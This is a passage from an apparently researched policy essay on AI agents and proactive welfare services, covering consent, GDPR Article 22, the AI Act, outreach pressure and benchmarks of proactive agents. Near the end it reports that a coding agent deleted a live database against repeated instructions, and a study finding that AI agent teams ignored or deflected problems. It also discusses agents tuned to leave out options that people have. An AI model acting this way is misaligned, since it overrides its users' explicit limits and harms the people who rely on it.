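Signing for her is especially awkward for a state-run agent, because it would represent her in a claim against the office that runs it. German civil law generally bars a representative from making a contract with themselves on someone else's behalf unless that person allows it. The rule wasn't written for benefit claims, but the reason for it applies here too, since the office saves money if its agent claims too little. The state can avoid the problem by not treating the agent as acting in her name. Either the office pays on its own initiative and is responsible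 for the facts it used, or she confirms the claim and is responsible for it herself.

### Why offices rarely rely on consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. According to the preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely to a public authority when it has much more power than they do. For example, a parent who needs money can't easily refuse a request from the office that pays it.

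Consent can still be free if refusing has no negative consequences. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a landowner who needs permits from a municipality and a province. The two offices may ask for her consent to merge her files, as long as they process her requests separately if she says no. Estonia's state portal seems to meet this standard, because people who refuse the personalised marriage service lose only the updates.

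Most proactive services instead rest on a legal duty or a public task, both of which need a basis in law. The GDPR lets people object to data use based on a public task, but not to data use based on a legal duty. People who see benefits as a debt want the state to have a duty to find everyone it owes. If parliament creates that duty, citizens lose their general right to object and can opt out only if the same law lets them. The Dutch bill on proactive services gives offices a power rather than a duty, but still includes an opt-out.

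Health data need a further justification. One justification the Dutch government gave is that the data are necessary for providing social services. The Council of State questioned this because some people deliberately don't use those services, and nobody has asked for the service when the search takes place. In its answer to the Council, published by the Tweede Kamer, the government argued that outreach is itself a social service, that the search helps people exercise their social security rights, and that reducing poverty is a substantial public interest.

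The public interest argument is the strongest. A search can help people who don't know their rights to exercise them, but not people who know their rights and have decided not to claim. The office can't tell the two groups apart until it has searched, so it has to justify searching the records of both.

### Telling people about the search

Purpose limitation and the duty to inform people still apply when an office doesn't need consent. The leading case is *Bara*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015 under the law that preceded the GDPR. Romania's tax agency had passed the declared incomes of self-employed people to the health insurance fund under an agreement between the two bodies, and the fund then demanded unpaid contributions from them. The court ruled that public bodies may not transfer and use data in this way without telling the people concerned.

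The GDPR keeps this duty but makes an exception where a law expressly provides for the transfer and protects people's interests, so a clear statute can replace a letter. That is reasonable for child benefit, where nearly everyone eventually gets a message. It is less reasonable for a means-tested top-up, where people the search excludes hear nothing and would have to read the statute to learn that an office had examined their income.

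An office could cheaply do more than the law requires by showing people a log of its searches, as Estonia's data tracker does for some databases. The log would include searches that found nothing, which would also help people whom the software had wrongly rejected see what it got wrong.

### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A state can authorise such decisions, but only through a law with suitable safeguards. If a decision rests on health data, the state also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An agent that awarded a benefit based on the maternity ward's note would have to meet this higher standard.

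Having a person approve what the software proposes isn't enough. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a woman, who was then unable to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

The ruling doesn't bind Britain, which has left the EU. But if staff at an EU office approved suspensions based on little more than a flag, as staff at the British tax authority did, the office would have trouble arguing that Article 22 didn't apply.

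Article 22 less obviously covers decisions in someone's favour, but the safer reading is that it includes automatic awards. Although the article exists to protect people, and a parent who receives 259 euros a month is unlikely to feel in need of protection, its text refers to legal effects without specifying that they must be harmful. The parallel EU rule for police data, by contrast, specifically mentions adverse effects. Guidelines that the European regulators endorsed in 2018 also list both being entitled to child benefit and being denied it as examples of legal effects.

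This reading also makes sense because an award is seldom favourable in every respect. When Germany's family benefits office pays the mother, it also decides not to pay the father. Estonia's software awarded a couple benefits for their third child but left out the large-family allowance. The reading also puts little extra burden on the state, which needs a law to pay without an application anyway and can put the safeguards in the same act.

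The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. A draft compromise among the member states dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the final text could differ.

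### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Because granting is included, an agent that only made decisions in the citizen's favour would still be high-risk. Software that follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act. Austria's automatic family allowance is therefore probably not covered, though a language model doing the same job would be.

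Only some proactive services count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, treats a system as high-risk if it invites people to a screening, such as a mammogram, and checks whether they are eligible. It does not treat a system as high-risk if it only identifies people who need preventive care, provided that nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude anyone, or if it suggests support services and pre-fills applications using anonymised data. These examples offer limited guidance for an agent that drafts a claim for a named mother, which can't be done with anonymised data. The Commission published its guidelines on high-risk systems as a draft, so these classifications may change.

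The current line gives offices a reason to target their letters loosely. An office that checks eligibility carefully before it writes to anyone takes on the duties for high-risk systems, while one that writes to everyone who looks poor may avoid them. In the Dutch pilot for pensioners, three-quarters of the people who got a letter turned out not to qualify, and a better check would have spared many of them the trouble. A sensible rule would place lighter duties on a check that only decides who gets a letter than on one that decides who gets money.

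The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 EU amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems in use before then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although the Act as adopted in 2024 also gave systems used by public authorities a final deadline of August 2030. A benefit office could therefore launch an agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for a while. The length of the exemption may depend on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, since developers release new models every few months.

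### Four ways of asking

The GDPR's rule that silence isn't consent applies only to consent to data use, so it doesn't stop a parliament from deciding that silence is enough for someone to receive a benefit. Estonia, which presumes that people want what the law gives them, already does this with its simplest family allowances.

The table compares four arrangements. "Opt-in" here means the office doesn't search a person's records until that person signs up. "Confirmation" means it searches first, then waits for the person to agree.

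| Arrangement | Who is left out | What silence means | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | People who never hear of the scheme or never get round to joining | No to the search and to the service | Easy, though the office can't unsee the records |
| Confirmation | People who miss or ignore the message | No to the service, after the search | Easy before the yes; afterwards the person may answer for errors they confirmed |
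| Opt-out | People whom the records miss | Yes to the service | Easy for next month's payment, harder for money already spent |
| No choice | People whom the records miss | Nothing | Hard, since the person has to prove the state wrong |

Opt-in protects privacy best but reaches the fewest people. Confirmation protects privacy less, and in Massachusetts it still lost a third of new members. Opt-out would have kept them, but it also includes people who would have refused if they had seen the notice. An office should be able to estimate their number by phoning a sample of people who didn't respond and asking whether they knew they could refuse.

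Some services are also harder to undo than others. A parent can usually return an unwanted payment, but an immigrant whom Oregon registered by mistake, and who then voted, can't take the vote back. So an opt-out that works well for child benefit may be reckless for voter registration, even though the office sends the same sort of letter in both cases.

### Applying for a family that has said no

South Korea plans to go further than all this and let officials apply without consent for households in urgent need that include a child or a person with a developmental disability. The automatic payments that parliament approved in October go to people who have stayed silent by not applying, while this plan also covers people who have refused.

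Supporters of acting without consent can appeal to urgent need. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without asking, because the patient can't answer and would probably say yes. The GDPR similarly lets offices use health data to protect someone's vital interests when that person is physically or legally unable to consent. Neither rule covers someone who can answer and says no. Urgency therefore justifies acting before officials have reached a family, and perhaps for a short time after the family refuses, while they find out why.

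The argument from the child's interests is stronger. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which South Korea has ratified, gives children their own right to benefit from social security and allows for applications made on a child's behalf. If a parent refuses to apply, the child loses something the parent had no right to give up, so an official who applies anyway isn't really overriding the parent's choice about the parent's own money.

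But the money has to reach the child, and the state would normally pay it to the parent who refused it. The parent may also have a reason for refusing that officials can't see. A mother hiding from a violent husband may fear that a new record will reveal her address, and a father may fear that a welfare visit will lead the state to take his children away. Officials who file without listening to the parent could make the child less safe.

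The argument doesn't apply to adults with developmental disabilities. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be able to decide whether to accept help. The UN convention on disability rights, which South Korea has also ratified, recognises such adults' legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Officials should therefore ask the disabled person before filing, and support them in deciding if necessary. If that person wants help and a relative refuses, the case for filing is at least as strong as for a child.

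Filing alone also doesn't get the family much, because applicants for basic living support must let officials check their finances. A plan that files without consent must therefore either check the family's finances without consent too or pay first and check later. Paying first is kinder to the family, especially as the plan would not require officials to recover overpayments.

On balance, the plan seems justified for children if a named official makes the decision, records the parent's reasons and has to decide again within a few months. An AI agent could find the household and prepare the file, but it shouldn't decide whether to override a refusal. That decision depends on why the parent said no, and a parent may tell a social worker during a home visit something they would never type into a chat window.

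### What citizens say and what they do

People seem to like the results of AI in government more than the idea of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain, recruited online to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work as they do now, some had AI doing it with clear benefits, and some added a paragraph about one risk: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people couldn't fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

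Respondents then rated their trust in the government and their agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The description of beneficial AI raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description included any of the risks, trust fell below its level for human officials and the sense of lost control rose to around 5.4. Between 66 and 71 percent of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

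The study had no questions about proactive services, such as whether a parent minds a payment that arrives unasked. People who have just read a warning about AI are also likely to sound worried about it. The most useful finding for proactive services comes from a pre-test with 301 people, in which the paragraph about the risk to contesting decisions lowered agreement that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state by 0.9 points. An agent that acts first should therefore probably come with an obvious way to object, even if few people use it.

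Far fewer people may ask for a service than say they want it. More than a third of South Koreans surveyed about the national AI service wanted its help with claiming support, but hardly any of the Californian families who could request a phone call about pandemic payments did so. The countries and services differ, but the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to plan an opt-in scheme around a poll.

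Behaviour can also mislead, because it depends on how the state asks. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed; when they had to opt out, 82 percent stayed in; and when they had to choose with no default, 79 percent said yes. In that case, silence under an opt-out was a much better guide to people's wishes than silence under an opt-in.

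Silence probably meant consent in Britain's Pension Credit payment study too, since the pensioners were alerted by a letter and a payment into their bank accounts, and hardly any opted out. People object in larger numbers when they learn of something they dislike. In June 2021, after newspapers covered a plan to collect family doctors' records for research and planning, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data, and the government postponed the plan. Many of them had presumably been silent before because they didn't know their data were being shared.

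### What a law for a state-run agent would have to specify

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reviewed an early draft of the proactive services bill in *Wetgevingstoets concept voor de Wet proactieve dienstverlening SZW* (2024). It said that a legal basis has to be clear, precise and foreseeable for the people it affects. The draft relied on older provisions that let offices obtain whatever data their tasks required, and the authority found that these set hardly any limits. It warned that without better reasons, the provisions might conflict with higher law and not be applicable.

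It asked for a list of the categories of data, the reason each is necessary, time limits for keeping them, and a joint register of people who had opted out, with clear responsibility for running it. It also asked the government to explain how far simpler rules and forms could achieve the same thing. That question is worth asking before building an agent to guide people through a form that the state could shorten.

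The list of data is harder to write for an agent that can read free text as well as registers. A register has fields, so a law can say that one office may see a pensioner's income, but a social worker's case note can contain anything, including a neighbour's gossip and the health of a relative unconnected with the claim. Permission to read "case notes" would be almost as vague as the provisions the authority rejected. The law should instead say which documents the agent may open, for which benefit, and which facts it may take from them. For a sole carer's benefit, it might allow only who lives with the child and since when.

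The law would also have to settle several things that no register query raises:

- **Which steps the agent may take alone.** Reading a file, writing to a person, drafting a claim, submitting it and paying the money are separate acts. Permission for one shouldn't imply permission for the next.
- **Who makes the statement.** If the office pays on the strength of the agent's inference, the law should say that the office made the statement, so that nobody can accuse the mother of lying about her household.
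- **What silence and refusal do.** The law should say for each benefit whether silence means yes, how long the person has to object, and whether the agent may ask again.
- **Who can change the result.** A person must be able to reach an official who has the power to correct the decision, and who doesn't just see the agent's own summary of the case.
- **Whether the agent's promises bind the office.** The Dutch Council of State warned that offices must avoid definite promises of a benefit before anyone has applied, because citizens may be entitled to rely on them.

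A letter can avoid promises with one cautious sentence that a lawyer has checked. But an agent writes a new answer each time, so a pensioner who asks it three times whether she qualifies may eventually get a plain yes. If she then gives up a part-time job because of that answer, the office should have to honour it or compensate her, because only the office could have prevented the mistake.

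## When outreach becomes pressure

Even a law that defines what a citizen's silence means may not limit how often an agent can ask. Suppose a pensioner tells the agent that she doesn't want an income top-up. It calls the next day with a better argument, and the day after with another, until she agrees just to stop the calls. She has formally consented, but she hasn't changed her mind about the benefit.

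If the agent tells her something true and relevant, such as that claiming won't reduce her widow's pension, it has given her a reason, and there is nothing wrong with that. Outreach becomes pressure when it makes refusing harder in a way that has nothing to do with whether the offer suits the person. Four signs of pressure are fairly easy to check from an office's records:

1. Refusing costs something, such as money, a morning of the person's time or access to another service.
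2. The office keeps making contact after the person has said no.
3. The message leaves out an alternative, such as claiming later or doing nothing.
4. The sender can also punish the person.

### Reminders, visits and defaults

A second letter to someone who hasn't answered is seldom pressure, because not answering isn't refusing. But the letter can become pressure if it tells a pensioner this is their "last chance" to claim when they could claim next year on the same terms, because it leaves out the option of waiting.

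A home visit is harder to judge. Most people find it harder to send a visitor away than to throw out a letter, and the visitor sees inside their home. These are modest drawbacks if the visitor deals only with claims. But if the visitor can also report signs of an undeclared partner, a pensioner who doesn't want the benefit may let them in anyway because they fear that refusing would look suspicious.

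A default, such as Austria's automatic tax refund, requires no action from citizens, so whether it pressures them depends on how hard it is to opt out. If the tax office made people come in for an appointment to decline the refund, it would be pressuring them, even if the letter and the payment stayed the same.

Some signs of pressure matter more than others. One call too many is a nuisance, but even a single polite message puts pressure on someone when it comes from an office that can stop their rent money.

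### What a conversational agent changes

A welfare official who phones people gets tired, has other work and feels awkward about asking a fifth time. That awkwardness has probably protected a lot of people from being pressured. An agent can ask a fifth time with almost no effort, in the same friendly tone. It can also change its argument after each answer, and it may have read in the person's file that she is behind on her electricity bill.

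The best measurements of how well language models persuade people come from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults in which one of 19 models tried to persuade participants of a position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

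A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions about 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Giving the models people's opinions, or details such as age and party, added surprisingly little to the effect, less than half a point on average.

Information helped most. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But accuracy fell under the same instruction. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. An agent that gave a pensioner twenty reasons to apply would presumably get some of them wrong, and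 she couldn't tell which.

An office could build such an agent without meaning to. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and let it choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised a small open model's effect on people's views from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model. An office that tries several versions of its agent and keeps whichever brings in the most claims does a cruder version of this. If people claim more often when the agent doesn't mention that they could wait until next year, the office will end up with an agent that leaves that out.

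Later work suggests the effect varies a lot with the setting. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points before the 2024 American presidential election and by around 10 points in Canada and Poland.

It's unclear how much of this applies to benefits. Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot and were paid to do so, whereas California's callers reached few of the families they rang about pandemic payments. Getting someone to change a rating on a scale is also much easier than getting them to find three payslips. So I expect the experiments overstate how much an agent could increase take-up.

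Other differences suggest that the experiments may understate a government agent's influence. Voters have already heard many arguments and can read the other side's case in a newspaper, but a pensioner who hears from the benefit office that she qualifies will probably believe it. The models in the experiments knew people's opinions and ages, not their debts or diagnoses, so the small effect of personalisation is weak evidence of how much it would help an agent that has read someone's file.

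### Welfare calls in South Korea

Bucheon, a city near Seoul, already uses an AI system to phone people who receive basic living support, or are just above the threshold for it, and tell them about benefits. According to Smart City Korea, a government website, the calls raised applications for flood insurance by 1,111 and for subsidised government grain by 1,519. Welfare applications rose by 29.7 percent overall from the same period a year earlier.

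The calls may well have worked, but these figures can't show it, because the city compared totals before and after without a group that got no calls. The flood insurance figure seems to be relative to the month before, and demand for flood insurance probably rises ahead of the rainy season anyway. The published results also leave out how many people answered, how many said no, and whether the system called the people who refused again, so readers can't tell whether the rise came from information or from persistence. The difference matters because the people Bucheon calls live partly on payments that the city administers, and some may feel they had better agree.

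In 2025 the city also used these benefit calls to screen 3,062 people for signs of dementia by analysing their speech. The system flagged 371 as high-risk, and the city linked 232 of those to a dementia centre, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bucheon City Launches Cognitive Health Screenings Using 'AI Welfare Call'*. The article doesn't say whether the other 139 refused, turned out to be healthy or couldn't be reached. This year's screening is open only to 1,000 people who registered in advance. That is an improvement, because people who answer a call about cheap rice shouldn't be unexpectedly tested for dementia.

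### When the helper can stop the money

Job-search support is the hardest case, because the body that offers help often also enforces the rules. Australia pays private companies, called providers, to help unemployed people find work. These companies also set each person's compulsory tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason.

After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it finds that they can, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third ends the payment, and it cannot start again for four weeks.

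In April 2022 parliament changed the law to let officials decide whether to cut or cancel a payment, which they had previously been required to do. Nobody changed the computer system to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the system unlawfully kept cancelling payments automatically, without anyone considering the person's circumstances. This affected 964 people before the employment department, DEWR, paused these cancellations in July 2024. The 2022 law also required the department to set up safeguards for digital decisions, which it still hadn't done by August 2025.

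A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that 46 percent of those 964 were First Nations people, who made up about 16 percent of the service's users.

The suspensions that come before a penalty matter more for the question of pressure. When someone in the Penalty Zone misses a task, the system stops their payment immediately and tells them to get back in touch. People in the earlier zones get five business days first. Services Australia investigated 18,170 of these failures between April 2022 and July 2024 and, after talking to the jobseeker, rejected 27 percent of them, or nearly 5,000. In about a fifth of the rejected cases the person had been ill, and in another fifth they had mixed up the date, the place or the task. Those conversations could have happened before the payments stopped. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone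 the five days.

The threat may also keep people from telling their provider things it needs to know. In the three months from July 2024, Services Australia found that 51 percent of the people it assessed couldn't meet the requirements in their plan, most often because of something they had only just disclosed. Some had presumably hidden a problem from a company that could penalize them. But the Ombudsman found that providers kept sparse records, so others may have mentioned their problem without the provider acting on it.

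People can also lose their payments soon after they are approved. O'Donovan (2026), in *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish*, describes a man who claimed in June 2025 and waited until 21 July for approval. Two days later his payment was cancelled because he hadn't agreed to a job plan in time.

Some of the paused penalties returned on 26 October 2026, and DEWR expects the rest to return in early 2027. Its secretary, Duggan, promised human involvement in key decisions in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, objects in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in the year before the pause.

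A government can reasonably attach conditions to unemployment benefit, and it isn't deceiving anyone if it states them openly. Problems arise when people can't tell duties from offers. If the provider suggests a training course, a jobseeker who could lose her payment will probably treat the suggestion as an order. An agent should tell her plainly that she has to attend Tuesday's appointment, but that the course is optional and skipping it won't affect her payment. The British government's planned agent for jobseekers will need to make the same distinction, as will any portal that lists military service beside benefits, as Estonia's does.

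### When leaving people alone is a failure of care

Welfare workers could object that these tests let an office give up too easily. A man who tells a caseworker to leave may be depressed, ashamed or afraid of a bill. If the office records his refusal and closes the file, it has put no pressure on him, but he may die alone.

Seoul runs a programme for households that refuse help. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that fewer of the 50 households in a survey refused contact after about three months of tailored support, though simply checking that people were all right didn't end their isolation. According to 이 (2026), in *복지사 1명이 100명 발굴… 접촉 응해도 10명 중 3명 ‘재고립’*, about three in ten reclusive households that accept contact become isolated again. These findings are evidence for patient visits by someone the person comes to know. They are much weaker evidence for automated check-in calls, which an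 agent could make most cheaply.

Contact after a refusal can also help without asking for anything. In a trial published in 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 843 people who had turned down further treatment after being in hospital for depression or suicidal thoughts. Half got short letters for five years, expressing concern and making no demands. Fewer of them died by suicide than in the other half, most clearly in the first two years. Later trials of similar letters have had mixed results, but the idea suggests that repeated contact becomes pressure when it repeats the request.

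Pressing someone who has refused help seems justified when serious harm is close, there is a specific reason to doubt the refusal, and the office can offer help that would prevent the harm. A person who has just attempted suicide often meets all of these conditions, since such crises tend to pass. Asia Business Daily reports that South Korea plans to let suicide prevention centres step in immediately without the person's consent. A counsellor's visit the next day is easy to defend, but anything that confines the person needs a doctor's judgment and a way to challenge it. A pensioner who doesn't want a top-up meets none of the conditions, unless she refused because of a mistake. In that case, the office should correct the mistake once and then stop.

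Offices often fail to meet the last condition. South Korea's crisis searches have flagged 9.45 million people since 2015, and 1.4 percent of them got emergency welfare, according to Seoul Shinmun's *위기신호 945만명 찾고도…긴급복지 손길은 고작 1.4%* (2026). If an official persuades a frightened family to open the door and then has nothing to give them, the next official will have a harder time persuading them.

The rewards planned for Korean officials who apply on others' behalf would make this judgment worse. A city could instead reward officials for cases that a second official later judges well handled, including those where the right decision was to accept a refusal.

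### Rules that an auditor could check

Most of these problems leave traces in an office's records, so the rules against them can be specific:

- **Contact has a limit.** For example, an agent might send two messages and make one call about a benefit, then stop for a year unless the person's circumstances change. Once someone says no, it stops at once. Only a named official can make an exception for an emergency, and has to write down why.
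- **A refusal goes on record and costs nothing.** The person gets a copy, and no other decision may use it. An auditor can check this by comparing people who refused with similar people who accepted, to see whether the first group later faced more investigations or longer waits.
- **Every message says what happens if the person does nothing,** and until when they can still claim. Auditors can pose as citizens, say no in different ways and count how often the agent tries again.
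- **The office doesn't choose between versions of its agent by the number of claims alone.** It should also ask a sample of people who claimed whether they felt pushed into it.
- **Different agents handle help and enforcement.** The helping agent has no tool for suspending a payment or recording a failure, and the enforcing agent can't read its notes.

In Australia, the last rule would stop the companies that help people find work from giving them demerits. Jobseekers might then have to explain themselves twice, so they should be able to send the helping agent's notes to the enforcing office when the notes support their case, for example by showing that they were ill on the day of a missed appointment.

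## Can AI agents be trusted to take the initiative?

Nearly all the evidence on proactive services comes from systems that follow fixed rules, such as Austria's family allowance and Australia's Robodebt. There seems to be no published trial of an AI agent that looks for people in need, decides for itself what would help them and then acts. Most government AI agents still wait for citizens to ask.

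Anyone deciding how much freedom to give an agent has to rely on indirect evidence, mainly laboratory tests of language models and the experience of officials who supervise other kinds of software.

### What government agents do now

Ukraine's Diia.AI works through a chat window. It can produce an income statement and pull up someone's pension, insurance, property and tax records in one conversation, as Parazzoli and Monge describe on Apolitical. Abu Dhabi's TAMM covers more than 940 services in a similar way. People can ask about their own records or have the system carry out a service.

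Both use a general model that reads a machine-readable description of each service, so agencies don't each have to build an agent. A mistake in a description affects everyone who uses that service, but officials can correct it in one place, and auditors can read the description.

In October 2025 Abu Dhabi also announced AutoGov, a part of TAMM that it says will renew licences, pay bills and book health appointments for people who switch it on. As with a standing order at a bank, the user agrees once and the system then acts whenever something falls due. AutoGov therefore takes the initiative but probably has little discretion, since acting on an expiry date requires no judgement.

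Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of assistants on public bodies' websites. It has mainly answered questions and handed people over to an official when it couldn't, so it is closer to a chatbot than an agent.

Britain announced in January 2026 that it would work with the AI company Anthropic to build an agent for jobseekers. The government promised that users would control what the agent remembers about them, but they also need to know what it may do without asking them.

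South Korea's AI National Secretary began as a pilot on 9 March 2026 in the apps of Naver and Kakao. A user types "issue my certificate", proves their identity once and receives the document, according to Asia Business Daily's *Just Say "Issue My Certificate" on Naver or Kakao App* (2026). The service can issue about 100 kinds of certificate and book more than 1,200 public facilities. Kakao (2026) says it also wants the service to recommend things unprompted. Seoul Shinmun reported that by late September the service was suggesting benefits in response to everyday questions.

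A single login is enough consent for a certificate, because getting one doesn't commit a person to anything. But Herald Business reported in September that people would also be able to join the national pension voluntarily through the service. Joining means paying contributions, so the agent should state the monthly amount and ask for separate consent.

Most of the figures governments publish about these systems are counts of users and services. They show that people find the agents convenient, but not how often an agent was wrong or whether anyone received money they would otherwise have missed.

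### South Korea's automatic applications

The Benefit Notifier on South Korea's Government24 portal analyses data the state already holds and tells people which benefits suit their age and circumstances. It has more than 4.15 million users, about one in twelve South Koreans. The government planned to have it apply for benefits too. In August Edaily reported that this would start in late November at the earliest, while in September Seoul Shinmun gave October as the expected start.

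The pilot of automatic benefit applications on the Government24 portal started on 1 December, according to 김 (2026), in *출산축하금·입영지원금 신청 안 해도 받는다…정부24 자동 신청 도입*. People agree in advance on the portal, and the system then checks whether they qualify, applies for them and shows them the result. It covers 19 local benefits connected with pregnancy, birth and childcare, large families, moving house and military service, including a birth grant in Sejong and lower water bills for large families in Daejeon.

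The pilot is a smaller step than the interior minister suggested in calling it the start of a great shift towards a state that approaches citizens first. People must opt in, so it misses those who never hear of it. The service the ministry describes also doesn't need a language model, because a fixed rule can check a birth date and an address.

It is still a sensible place to begin, because the system only submits an application, so a mistake should normally lead to a refusal rather than a debt. The ministry says it will look at how offices process the applications and how convenient users find the service before it adds more benefits. It should also publish how many of the automatic applications fail, because that would be the first public measure of how often the system is wrong about people.

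### Knowing when to step in

An agent that acts unprompted can err by bothering people who don't need anything or by overlooking people who do.

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models choose when to offer help. They gave each model a record of what someone was doing at a computer, such as writing or programming. The model had to propose a task or stay silent, and a second model, trained on people's judgments, decided whether the user would have accepted. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, offered help almost every time the user wanted it, but about half of its offers were unwanted.

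The researchers combined the two kinds of mistake into one score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of offers the user wanted, and *R* is the share of wanted offers the model made. If *P* is 0.48 and *R* is 0.98, the score is about 0.64. The best score was 0.66, from a small model the researchers had trained for the task.

A score like this gives missed cases and false alarms about equal weight, which is wrong for most public services. A false alarm about a pension top-up wastes a few minutes, while a missed case can cost someone thousands of euros. A false alarm can be worse than a missed case when it leads to a payment that the office may later reclaim. Even if half of all offers were unwanted, that would be an improvement on the Dutch letters to pensioners, since three-quarters of the people who got one didn't qualify.

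Overlooked cases were the bigger problem in *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could search a person's documents and messages, find a problem nobody had pointed out, and choose the right action. This task is much closer to what a benefit agent would do with a case file. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 40 percent of the time.

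Those models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably miss fewer problems, but it is less clear that they would make fewer unwanted offers. Whether someone wants help depends on things that may not be in any file, such as a mother's expectation that the father will move back in.

The rule for acting or asking depends on the probability that the agent is right, but developers usually test models in a way that makes this probability unreliable. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses therefore scores better than one that admits it doesn't know.

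"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where a correct one earns one point. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. In the earlier example of a benefit office, paying automatically was better than making an offer only when the agent's chance of being right was above about 87 percent. To hold its agent to that threshold, the office would deduct about 6.7 points for every wrong payment in its tests. If it counts only the percentage of cases the agent gets right, it will select an agent that guesses.

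### Help that nobody asked for

Even correct help can be unwelcome. The most controlled studies come from programming, where researchers can measure both the work and people's reactions to the assistant. In *Need Help?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 65 programmers either an ordinary chat assistant or one that made suggestions unprompted. The unprompted suggestions helped people get 12 to 18 percent more done, but participants liked the assistant less when it made suggestions too often.

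Programmers have a task in front of them and can judge a suggestion in seconds, but a pensioner who gets a message about a top-up has to work out whether it's true, whether it's a scam and what happens if she says yes.

In two experiments with 761 and 571 people, reported in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had participants read descriptions of a workplace assistant that either waited for a request or stepped in without being asked. Participants felt more threatened when the assistant stepped in unasked, and were less willing to accept its help or use it again. In the first experiment, they also found help from an AI more threatening than help from a person.

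These were imagined situations at work, where accepting help can look like incompetence. People may feel differently about accepting money that parliament has granted them, particularly if the message makes that clear. But shame is one of the reasons people give for not claiming, so an agent will probably do worse if it opens with "you seem to be struggling" than with "you are entitled to this".

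### Getting the rules right

An agent also has to apply the law correctly to the people it contacts. *TaxCalcBench*, which the tax software company Column Tax published in July 2025, gave models all the information they needed to complete 51 simplified American tax returns. The best model got fewer than a third right. The models misread tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

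Newer models are much better at calculation, and an agent can hand the arithmetic to ordinary software. Eligibility errors are harder to remove because they come from misunderstanding a rule or a person's situation.

People may also trust a government's agent more than they should. When Britain's Government Digital Service tested a chatbot on GOV.UK with about a thousand users, nearly 70 percent found the answers useful, but the service concluded in January 2024 that they weren't accurate enough for a government site. It also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. An agent that contacts people first, in the government's name and with their own details in the message, will seem even more credible.

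### When agents overreach

Some agents do things nobody authorised. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company responded by separating test databases from live ones. That was the right response, because restricting an agent's access works even when the agent ignores instructions. An agent that only drafts claims shouldn't have access to the payment system.

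*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks and found that teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

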